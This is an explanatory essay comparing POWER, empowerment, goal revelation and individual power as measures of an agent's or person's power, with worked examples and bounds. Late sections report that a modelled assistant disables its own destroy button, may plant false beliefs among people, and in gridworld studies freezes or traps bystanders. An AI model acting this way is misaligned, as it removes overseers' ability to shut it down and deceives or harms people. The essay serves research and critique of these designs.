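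POWER and empowerment often disagree in noisy environments, even those not designed to make them disagree. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Every state had eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. One of their scores is the agent's best chance of reaching each outcome, averaged over the five, which is the average optimal value for tasks that each reward a single outcome. Its rank correlation with empowerment (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.58, so the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order.

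### Empowerment that alternates with the horizon

Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment in an appendix. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. They also give a small environment where empowerment has no limit as the horizon n grows, because its value depends on whether n is even, so taking the limit does not always avoid the choice.

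In an environment with a hall and two side rooms, the agent's empowerment does not converge as the number of steps grows. From the hall, the agent must enter one of the rooms, and from either room it must return to the hall on the next step. Starting in the hall, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number of steps it is always back in the hall, so its empowerment is 0.

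POWER does not have this difficulty. The agent visits the better room on odd steps and the hall on even steps. With uniformly distributed rewards, the hall therefore has the same POWER as the earlier state whose neighbor sends the agent back, and that value approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

Ji and colleagues' random stopping time also removes the alternation. The agent's location reveals its choice of room only if the process stops on an odd step, which happens with probability γ/(1 + γ). The capacity is therefore γ/(1 + γ) bits, which approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1. A discounted sum over horizons, like the one Schneider and colleagues use, also converges. Here it is 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − λ²). The alternation is thus an argument against a single fixed horizon, which these later definitions don't use.

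### Equal empowerment with different control

In a deterministic environment, empowerment depends on how many states an agent can reach but not on how long it can stay in them. Turner and colleagues raise this objection to reachability measures in general. It applies to two of the states compared earlier for POWER, the one whose neighbor sends the agent back and the one with two places to stay. From either state, the agent can reach two states at every horizon, so empowerment is always 1 bit, but POWER is higher for the state with two places to stay.

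A random stopping time also distinguishes this pair, because it accounts for how long the agent can stay in each state. At γ = 0.9, the capacity is 0.30 bits if the agent must return from the neighboring state and 0.76 bits if it can stay there.

The other main example in Turner and colleagues' appendix is harder to repair. In it, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. Two buildings illustrate the essential difference. In both, the agent starts in a foyer, moves to a left or right hallway, and then enters a left or right room, where it stays. In the restricted building, each hallway leads only to the room on its own side. In the connected building, each hallway has doors to both rooms.

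The agent can be in either of two hallways after one step, and in either of two rooms after two or more steps. Empowerment in the foyer is therefore 1 bit at every horizon in both buildings. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step in the left hallway and the right room, and nothing elsewhere. The agent can collect both rewards in the connected building, but only one of them in the restricted building.

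POWER is higher in the connected building, where the agent picks the better hallway and then, independently, the better room. Its value there is 2/3 at every discount rate. In the restricted building, the agent has to choose a hallway and a room as a pair, and POWER is 0.62 at γ = 0.5 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9. The gap disappears as γ approaches 0, because only the hallway matters, and as γ approaches 1, because only the room does.

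The ranking doesn't depend on a uniform reward distribution. Every path in the restricted building has a counterpart in the connected one, so by Turner and colleagues' permutation theorem, the connected building has at least as much POWER for most permutations of any bounded reward distribution.

The early version of the appendix also considers adding up discounted empowerment over all horizons, or choosing a single policy to maximize the whole sum. It rejects both because an agent that chooses at random among its options achieves 1 bit at every horizon in either building, so the two buildings have equal sums.

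Schneider and colleagues' discounted empowerment has the same limitation, and so does using a random stopping time. Whether the agent stops in a hallway or a room, its location reveals which one it chose. An observer therefore learns 1 bit, and the capacity is γ bits in both buildings. Tiomkin and colleagues' process empowerment doesn't distinguish the buildings either, because there is no noise for the agent to react to.

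| Measure in the foyer | Restricted building | Connected building |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment at any horizon (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted sum of empowerment, λ = 0.95 (bits) | 20 | 20 |
| Empowerment with random stopping, γ = 0.9 (bits) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| POWER, uniform rewards, γ = 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Number of possible paths | 2 | 4 |

The last row shows a possible remedy. In the later version of their appendix, Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could handle both of their examples if it measured the capacity from actions to whole trajectories under stationary policies, which respond the same way whenever the agent is in a given state. They still consider POWER better suited to MDPs because it is based on optimal value.

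Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment over whole trajectories. In deterministic environments, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, which is 1 bit for the restricted building and 2 bits for the connected one. POWER ranks the two buildings in the same order.

However, their definition lets the agent's choices depend on its entire history, which makes a large difference over long horizons. In the hall with two side rooms, a deterministic stationary policy picks the same room on every visit, so such policies produce only two trajectories and the capacity is 1 bit at every horizon. An agent that can vary its choice gains another bit on each visit to the hall, so its capacity grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

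Counting trajectories can create a new disagreement with POWER. An agent with two places to stay can follow 1,024 different trajectories in ten steps, for a capacity of 10 bits. An agent at an eight-door junction can follow only eight, for 3 bits. But with uniform rewards, POWER is higher for the second agent (0.89) than for the first (0.67), because nearly all of the 1,024 trajectories go back and forth between the same two places, which adds nothing to POWER.

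## Bounds between average value and empowerment

POWER and empowerment can rank two states in opposite orders, but a highly empowered state might still be certain to have some minimum average value. Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for finite environments. An agent in state s has a set of skills. It learns a randomly drawn reward function r, then follows whichever skill earns the most. With normalized occupancies, whose entries add up to 1, its average reward per step is

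J(s) = E[max ρ_z · r, over all skills z]

Each state's reward is an independent Gaussian with a mean of zero. Its variance in state s′ is 1/b(s′), where b is a reference distribution that gives every state some probability and is usually uniform. For any set of skills and any probabilities of choosing them,

J(s) ≥ I(S; Z) / (c√(2π)) ≈ I(S; Z) / 2.02

The mutual information is in nats, and c ≈ 0.805 is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x for positive x.

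Earlier results linked information to reward under different assumptions. Eysenbach and colleagues' regret theorem is about the worst possible task and assumes the agent can move directly to any occupancy, with a penalty. In Ji and colleagues' theorem, the agent only has to pick one of the skills it already has. The bound in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is about average reward but requires γ close to 1. Its proof also assumes that the distant future stops depending on the current state and action, which is false at a junction where the choice of door determines everything that follows. Ji and colleagues' theorem holds at such junctions and at every discount rate.

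### Why the reward variance depends on the number of states

With n states and a uniform b, every reward has variance n. Ji and colleagues chose this scaling so that dividing the world into finer states wouldn't change the result. In their example, an agent spends shares p₁ and p₂ of its time in two states. Each reward has variance 2, so the agent's return has variance 2p₁² + 2p₂².

Splitting each state into two halves that the agent visits equally often gives four states, so each reward now has a variance of 4. Each half of the first state contributes 4 × (p₁/2)² = p₁², and together they contribute 2p₁², as before. If the variance of each reward were fixed at 1, splitting the states would halve the variance of the return, because independent rewards partly cancel.

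The scaling cancels the effect of a split only if the agent can't choose which half to enter. If it can choose, it has more options and J increases, much as it would with the many harmless states in Thorstad's Dreamland.

Setting the variance of every reward to 1 shrinks both J and its lower bound by a factor of √n, so the guarantee is weak in large environments. With 10,000 states, 1 bit of mutual information guarantees an average return of only 0.0034. A better proof could not raise this bound much. For example, an agent might be able to choose between two halves of the environment but then spend its time evenly across the 5,000 states in the half it chooses. Its return is an average of 5,000 independent rewards, so even the better half gives only 0.008 on average.

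### How the proof works

The proof measures how far each skill's occupancy is from the average occupancy ρ̄ of all the skills:

u_z(s′) = (ρ_z(s′) − ρ̄(s′)) / √b(s′)

The length ‖u_z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its root mean square over the skills, L, connects return to information:

J ≥ L/√(2π) and L ≥ I/c

To prove the inequality for J, pick any skill z. The best skill earns at least as much as z, and at least as much as the skills earn on average. Let x be the return of z and y the return of ρ̄. Then J is at least the average of the larger of the two, which is

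max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

The rewards have mean zero, so (x + y)/2 averages to zero. The difference x − y is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation ‖u_z‖. Its absolute value averages √(2/π)‖u_z‖, and half of that is ‖u_z‖/√(2π). J is at least this large for every skill, so it is at least L/√(2π).

The inequality for L starts from what an observer learns about the skill by seeing the state:

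I(S; Z) = Σ ρ̄(s′) × KL(p(z|s′) ‖ p(z))

By a standard inequality, each KL divergence is at most ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the average squared relative difference between the two distributions. By the definition of c, ln(1 + χ²) is at most c√χ². By Bayes' rule, ρ̄(s′) × √χ² equals the root mean square of ρ_z(s′) − ρ̄(s′) over the skills. The sum of these root mean squares over the states is at most L, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and because the entries of b add up to 1. The mutual information is therefore at most cL.

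### How close the bound is

Suppose an agent can choose any of K target states and stay there. The table leaves out the time the agent spends in the starting state, so each reward has a variance of K.

| Targets | Average return of the best skill | L/√(2π) | Bound from mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 4.03 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 3.97 | 2.28 |

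With up to eight targets, nearly all of the gap comes from the inequality for J, which compares only one skill with the average. With 100 targets, the true return is 11 times the bound. Ji and colleagues also found in their experiments that the bound loosens as the number of targets grows.

The bound is also tighter when the agent has more control. Suppose there are four targets, and the agent reaches the one it chose with probability t and otherwise lands on one of the four at random. The average return is 2.06t, since value is linear in the occupancy. As t decreases, mutual information falls much faster, roughly with the square of t. At t = 0.1, the average return is 0.21, but the bound is only 0.007. Empowerment therefore understates how much an agent with slight control over many outcomes can gain.

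### The link to POWER

Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, but in a finite environment the definition also works for Gaussian ones, because the maximum is over finitely many visit distributions. The current state's reward, which POWER leaves out, averages zero here, so POWER is (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s)]. If the skills include every policy, (1 − γ) × E[V*(s)] is the same as J(s), and POWER equals J(s)/γ. Applying the theorem to the skills that achieve potential empowerment gives

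POWER(s) ≥ potential empowerment of s / (2.02γ)

Including more policies can only raise the left side.

At a junction with N doors, potential empowerment is γ ln N nats, so the discount rate cancels. With two doors, POWER is 0.98 and the bound is 0.34. With ten doors, POWER is 5.10 and the bound is 1.14. Inside a locked room, both are zero.

A similar guarantee holds for rewards that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The proof uses the Gaussian distribution only to find the average size of x − y. For uniform rewards, Khintchine's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent variables, gives a smaller but still positive value. In an environment with n states, the result is

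POWER(s) ≥ 1/2 + 0.11 × potential empowerment / (γ√n)

### A bound in the other direction

Ji and colleagues do not give an upper bound on average value, but one follows from their theorem that potential empowerment is the radius C of the smallest KL ball containing every reachable occupancy. Let q be the center of that ball and p any reachable occupancy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return of p exceeds the return of q by at most their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, and no reachable occupancy has a divergence greater than C. For every reward function, therefore,

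(1 − γ) × V*(s) ≤ q · r + √(C/2)

Averaged over reward functions r, the normalized optimal value is at most the average reward of the central occupancy q plus √(C/2), where C is the empowerment in nats. The agent can produce q itself by choosing among the best skills at random, so its optimal return is at least q · r. The gain from adapting to a known task is therefore between 0 and √(C/2).

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms but sometimes ends up in the wrong one. The table again leaves out the time before the agent enters a room.

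| Chance of entering the chosen room | Empowerment (nats) | Limit on the gain | Gain on the most favorable task | Average gain, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.256 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

The most favorable task gives a reward of 1 in one room and 0 in the other. The limit is nearly exact for that task, but the average gain across tasks is a third as large because two uniform rewards differ by 1/3 on average.

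The bound is useful mainly when empowerment is low. With uniform rewards, the central occupancy earns 1/2 on average, so when empowerment is above 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible return. The bound also limits only what the agent gains by adapting to the task. For example, an agent locked in a room that has high reward under every task has zero empowerment but high average value.

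### Fewer bits but more value

Neither bound implies that the more empowered of two states has the higher average value. Subtracting the return of ρ̄ from every skill's return does not change J, because that return averages zero. This leaves

J = E[max u_z · g, over all skills z]

where the entries of g are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. This quantity is the Gaussian width of the set of vectors u_z. Roughly, it measures how far the set extends in a random direction, averaged over directions. It depends on straight-line distances, while empowerment depends on KL divergences.

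Ji and colleagues compare two starting states to show how the two measures differ. From one, the agent can enter either of two rooms with certainty. From the other, it can aim for any of three rooms, but it enters the chosen room only 77% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. The two-room state has more empowerment (1 bit compared with 0.57) but a lower J (0.80 compared with 0.95).

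This comparison uses a reward variance of 2 for the two-room state and 3 for the three-room state. If both states belong to one environment, they should share a reward distribution, and the result then depends on how reliable the agent's choices are:

| Measure | Two rooms, always reliable | Three rooms, 77% reliable | Three rooms, 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
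| J, variance equal to the number of rooms | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| J, variance of 1 for every room | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.592 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.675 |

With shared rewards, the ranking no longer reverses under Ji and colleagues' numbers, but it does with a slightly more reliable three-room state. The same reversal occurs for ordinary POWER with uniform rewards.

Errors reduce information proportionally more than they reduce value. At 80% reliability, the agent keeps 70% of the advantage that the best of three rooms has over an average one, but only 42% of the 1.58 bits it would have with perfect control, because it often ends up in a room it wasn't aiming for.

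### Continuous environments and smooth rewards

In a continuous environment, an agent may be able to choose among many states that are very close together. Ji and colleagues construct environments in which each of K skills leads to its own target and all the targets lie within a distance ε of one point. Empowerment is γ ln K, as at any junction with K doors. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

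For example, suppose a million targets lie within a centimeter of a point, the reward changes by at most 1 per meter, and γ is 0.9. The agent has 17.9 bits of empowerment, but choosing the best target instead of the worst raises its return by at most 0.018. With a continuum of targets, its empowerment is infinite and the gain is still at most 0.018.

The theorem for finite environments does not apply here because it assumes independent rewards, which are not smooth. Two neighboring points are as likely to have very different rewards as two distant ones, so a million adjacent targets offer a million chances of a high reward. Ollivier describes the continuous version of these rewards as white noise. The total reward in a region is Gaussian, with a variance equal to the region's share of the data, so the average reward there has a variance of 1 divided by that share. For a region with a millionth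 of the data, the standard deviation of the average reward is 1,000. Tasks such as moving a robot arm close to an object have much smoother rewards.

POWER has the same problem if it uses independent rewards. With uniform rewards, a junction with a million doors to adjacent points has a POWER of 0.999999. Averaging over smooth reward functions instead would correct this.

Empowerment has no reward distribution to change, but added noise can make it depend on distance, as in Jung and colleagues' simulations. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* adds noise of a fixed size to every action. Suppose an agent uses one of two equally likely skills, and this noise gives their final positions Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation. If the means are ten standard deviations apart, the final position gives nearly 1 bit of information about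 which skill the agent used. If they are half a standard deviation apart, it gives about 0.04 bits. The size of the noise determines how far apart final positions must be to be told apart reliably, so a designer has to match it to the distances over which rewards change.

The upper bound on average value still holds in continuous environments because Pinsker's inequality does not require a finite number of states. Low empowerment therefore limits what an agent can gain by adapting, even though high empowerment no longer guarantees a gain.

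### Rewards that vary where the agent has no control

The theorem also assumes that the reward distribution treats all states alike. Ji and colleagues extend it to Gaussian rewards that are correlated or vary more in some states than in others. The lower bound then shrinks by a factor of √λ, where λ is the variance of the scaled rewards in the direction in which they vary least (a direction is a weighted combination of the states' rewards).

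Suppose the rewards at a ten-door junction differ from task to task, but in each task all ten rooms have the same reward. The agent can choose any room, but its choice never affects its reward. Ji and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for any finite amount of empowerment and any total reward variance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for goals: an agent's capacity over features of the environment can grow without limit even if those features are worthless to every candidate goal.

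Uneven rewards can also reverse rankings in less extreme cases, even when all rooms have the same average reward. If a junction has two doors to rooms with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best room's reward averages 0.67. If it has ten doors to rooms with rewards drawn uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55, the best room's reward averages only 0.54. The ten-door junction has lower POWER, although its empowerment is more than three times as high.

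However, the revised bound can be too pessimistic. If every task gives the corridor of a junction a reward of exactly 0, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears, even though the agent gains as much as before from choosing among the rooms. The guarantee should depend on how much rewards vary between the outcomes the agent can control. The proof contains such a bound before Ji and colleagues simplify it to λ.

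### A partial answer to Salge's hypothesis

Ji and colleagues describe their theorem as a partial answer to Salge and colleagues' hypothesis that seeking empowerment produces behavior useful for a range of goals. In a finite environment whose rewards are independent and treat all states alike, an agent with high potential empowerment is certain to benefit from adapting to its task. The hypothesis, however, requires average value to rise when the agent moves to a more empowered state, and a higher guaranteed minimum does not ensure that.

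With uniform rewards, the bounds prove that one state has more POWER than another if the first state's lower bound is above the second's upper bound. This requires a very large difference in empowerment. In an environment with three states, for example, the bounds can prove that a state with 1 bit of empowerment has more POWER than another only if the other has less than about 0.006 bits. They can't prove that a junction with ten doors has more POWER than one with two.

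The theorem also assumes that the agent learns its task after reaching the state. It therefore supports seeking empowerment to prepare for an unknown task, but not during a known one, when a detour to a more empowered state uses up time.

Empowerment exactly equals one measure of how quickly an agent can reach goals. Ji and colleagues imagine an agent that makes repeated runs from the same starting state, each ending at a random time, until a run ends in a target state. The agent can either pick a new skill at random for every run or commit to one skill. Committing reduces the expected number of runs by some factor, and potential empowerment is the average logarithm of that factor under the best set of skills.

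At the two-door junction with γ = 0.9, if the door is chosen at random, a run ends in room 1 with probability 0.45, so reaching room 1 takes 2.2 runs on average. Always choosing door 1 halves this to 1.1 runs, a gain of 1 bit. The gain is the same for room 2 but zero for the corridor, where a tenth of runs end, so the average gain is 0.9 bits.

In gridworlds with a wall across the middle and γ = 0.95, Ji and colleagues found that empowerment was highest at the gap in the wall, where committing to one side saves a lot of time. But this average weights each target by how often the agent's skills end there, while the usefulness of empowerment for real tasks depends on how often those tasks require each target.

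## Goal attainment, goal revelation and empowerment

People want only some of the outcomes available to them, and they do not always know how to achieve them. A measure of a person's power can account for both by listing goals the person might have and estimating how likely they would be to attain each one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such a measure, called individual power, as a basis for AI assistants meant to empower people without knowing what they want.

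A goal here is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching any state in the set. Let C(s, g) be the discounted probability that a person in state s attains goal g when pursuing it. C is 1 if s already meets the goal and 0 if the process has ended without meeting it. Otherwise it is γ times the expected C of the next state. Individual power combines these probabilities over all the goals, using an exponent ζ:

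individual power of s = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

Someone who can attain any one of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The probability of attaining each goal comes from a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, so it can reflect their mistakes and ignorance, much as Turner and colleagues' suboptimal POWER does.

Each C is also the value of a task that pays 1 when the person attains the goal and then ends. With N goals and an exponent of 1, the sum is N times the average of these values:

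individual power = log₂ N + log₂(average goal value)

Since N is the same in every state, individual power then ranks states in the same order as average goal value. At the two-door junction with γ = 0.9 and one goal per state, the values are 1 for the corridor and 0.9 for each room, which average 0.933. Individual power is 1.49 bits at the junction and 0 inside a room.

### Why the exponent must be more than 1

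Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Several of these, such as the axiom that adding an unreachable goal makes no difference, imply that individual power depends on a sum with one term per goal. Each term is C raised to an exponent because another axiom requires that discounting every C by the same factor never changes which of two states ranks higher. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two unrelated situations add up.

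The exponent comes from an axiom about reliability. Individual power must rise if one goal becomes less attainable and a goal that was already more attainable gains the same amount. An exponent of 1 would leave the sum unchanged, so the exponent must be greater than 1.

In the table, the person has four possible goals and makes a single choice. Discounting and goals already met are left out.

| What the person can choose | Average chance per goal | Power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Power, ζ = 2 (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
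|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two goals, for certain | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two coin tosses, each between two different goals | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any of four goals, with a 60% chance of success and otherwise one of the others at random | 60% | 1.26 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The axiom ranks the certain choice above the coin tosses, whereas average value and empowerment rate the two equally. But with ζ = 2 it also ranks the certain choice above the 60% chance at any of four goals. If all four goals are equally likely, the person would get what they want more often with the 60% chance. The axiom therefore builds in a preference for dependable control, and someone who cares only about the overall chance of success has reason to reject it.

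Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent ζ to 2, partly for symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of individual power. If chance picks the outcome whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2. Empowerment is 0 when chance picks the outcome.

They also prove that individual power at ζ = 1 is at least as high as empowerment for a single choice by a fully rational person, when every outcome counts as a goal. This can fail if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power but not empowerment.

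### A chain of inequalities

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose a person is equally likely to have any of N goals, and an observer watches the states the person passes through. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and this trajectory, or how much the observer learns about the goal. It is at most log₂ N bits.

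They prove that if no trajectory attains two goals and no goal is already met at the start, then

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to states ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an observer can be who usually guesses correctly. The observer guesses whichever goal the trajectory attained. If people attain their goals with an average probability p, this guess is right at least that often. The remaining uncertainty has two parts: whether the guess is right, which is at most the entropy h(p) of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and which of the other N − 1 goals is correct if it is wrong. So for p of at least 1/N,

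goal revelation ≥ log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

With two goals and p = 0.9, goal revelation is at least 0.53 bits. It equals 0.53 bits if every failure attains the other goal. If failures instead lead to outcomes that fit neither goal, the observer learns the goal 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

The next inequality needs directed information because people react to what they see. Suppose a lamp flickers at random and someone raises a hand whenever it lights. The hand and the lamp have high mutual information, although the hand has no effect on the lamp. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, avoids this by asking at each step how much the actions so far tell about the next state, given all the earlier states:

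directed information = Σₜ I(actions up to step t; state at t | earlier states)

In the lamp example it is zero. A person's goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, so goal revelation cannot exceed the directed information. The two are equal if the person follows a deterministic policy for each goal. Randomness in the person's behavior, such as exploration, can add directed information that reveals nothing about the goal.

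The last inequality holds because empowerment, measured here over whole trajectories, is the largest directed information that any way of choosing actions achieves.

Goal revelation can fall short of log₂ N because people with different goals may behave the same way, or because different behavior may lead to similar trajectories. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behavior, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal.

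### High empowerment with no attainable goal

The inequalities give no guarantee in the other direction. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person in a hall has three steps to reach their goal, which is one of four rooms. The hall also has a board with seven switches. An assistant can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both.

| What works | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining each goal |
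|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

When the switches work, the person can flip any of the seven or wait at each of three steps. These eight distinguishable choices per step give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. When the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 trajectories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore lock all the doors.

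The result also holds if we count only final states instead of whole trajectories. In three steps, the person can reach 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits), but only five final states when the doors work (2.32 bits).

Maximizing POWER leads to the same choice if every state has an independent uniform reward. With unlimited time and γ close to 1, the person could keep the switches in any of 128 arrangements, so POWER would be 0.99, compared with 0.83 when the doors work. This is consistent with the lower bound on average value that Ji and colleagues prove for random rewards, because such rewards make the switches as important as the rooms.

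The doors score higher on individual power only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for example if the list includes many variations of one goal and few of another. To avoid choosing, they consider making every state a goal. Without discounting, that would give the switches 6 bits and the doors 2.32 bits, so the assistant would lock the doors again.

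### Goal revelation without attainment

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, depending on which of two rooms they want to reach. The button takes them there 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them in the hall. Someone then swaps the wires, but the person keeps pressing the same button for each room.

| Wiring | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining each goal | Floor set by attainment (bits) |
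|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Swapped | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal, because the person always ends up in the wrong room or in the hall. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that reassigning the results of pursuing each goal in this way never changes goal revelation. An assistant that maximized goal revelation would have no reason to correct the wiring.

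Empowerment stays at 0.9 bits too, since the person could still choose between the rooms. Average optimal value is also unchanged, because an optimal policy would use the other button. Individual power changes only because it depends on a model of what the person does. If the person were modeled as knowing about the swap, individual power would not change either.

Mutual-information skill discovery avoids this difficulty because the agent assigns its own codes to skills. Unlike a person's goals, which have a fixed meaning, these codes mean nothing beforehand, so two skills can exchange codes without any loss.

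Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that holds even when goals overlap. Companies could estimate it from records of people using a system, by comparing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often a trajectory would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If these rates are 90% and 30%, goal revelation is at least 1.15 bits. They propose using the bound to monitor whether people are losing power over time, and warn against training a system on it because that would corrupt the measurement. But anyone who can calculate the bound already knows how often people attain their goals, which is more direct evidence of what they can do.

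### Agreement in random environments

Both examples are deliberately extreme. To compare the measures in more ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the 1,000 random environments in which the rank correlation between empowerment and average attainment was 0.58. The goals were the five possible outcomes in each state, and the person always chose the action most likely to attain the current goal.

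| Measures compared | Average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Environments where they agreed on the best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and attainment | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and attainment | 0.58 | Not reported |

Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same top state only 2% of the time, so these measures have much in common. Even when their top states differed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest attainment ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation on average, and the state with the highest goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

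Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the design favored agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so the person had nothing like the switchboard to control. The person also knew which action best served each goal, so there were no swapped wires. Adding either feature could eliminate the corresponding agreement. Correlations were also lower in larger environments. With eight outcomes and twelve actions instead of five outcomes and eight actions, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell to 0.70, and the one between goal revelation and attainment fell to 0.56.

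### What an assistant would do with individual power

Heitzig and Potham predict that an assistant that increases individual power would limit how many options it offers. In their model, the person is e^β times as likely to choose the intended option as any other particular one. The best number of options is then about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options. The person would choose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 17% if there were 100 options. An assistant that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes. An assistant that used individual power with an exponent of 1 would do the same, because the sum of the chances of success keeps rising as options are added.

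The assistant would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, γ is 0.99, and the person has to start over if they don't confirm a command. The discounted chance that the assistant does what the person wants is 0.89 if it obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice lowers this chance slightly because of the delay.

For a group, Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers in a way that gives priority to those with the least:

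group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power), summed over people

With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. The assistant tries to keep group power high over time.

Some of the predicted behavior is less welcome. In a model where the assistant controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work, it usually leaves the pause button working, because a pause deprives people of its help only temporarily. It disables the destroy button because destruction would deprive them of it permanently. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which includes a gridworld learning experiment, lists the same risks.

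Both papers describe it as unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power as the assistant measures it. But people may want to destroy an assistant because its measurements are wrong. Heitzig and Potham concede that their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, so their assistant favors actions with higher scores but doesn't always choose the highest.

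### Helping one person at another's expense

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trained an assistant to increase one person's effective empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how such an assistant affects a bystander. They generated 5 × 5 gridworlds in which a user and a bystander walked to changing goals while an assistant moved boxes. One kind of assistant maximized the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither took the bystander into account.

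The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

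Yang and colleagues count any decrease in a bystander's influence when computing these rates, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score 50%. Most of the rates therefore do not show that bystanders lost influence on balance, though the 96% rate does. The recorded behavior shows how losses occur. Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, and others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

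Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander to keep them from interfering with the user. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

They also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. Designers would also still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

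### Empowerment and coding assistants

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a person types. These models often write a long passage that includes a wrong guess about what the person wants. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to complete predictable code and stop before the person's next real decision.

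The method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold, then trains the assistant to produce it. This requires no human ratings. In the experiments, another language model wrote the programs, standing in for a human programmer.

The effective empowerment of a person's next piece of text is its mutual information with the later text, which cannot exceed the entropy of that next piece. Predictable text therefore has low empowerment, and the assistant can write it without taking much influence away from the person. Unpredictable text can also have low empowerment. For example, the wording of a comment can be hard to predict and have no effect on the rest of the program. A variable's name may have high empowerment because it appears repeatedly,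 yet make no difference to whether the program works, like the switches in the hall.

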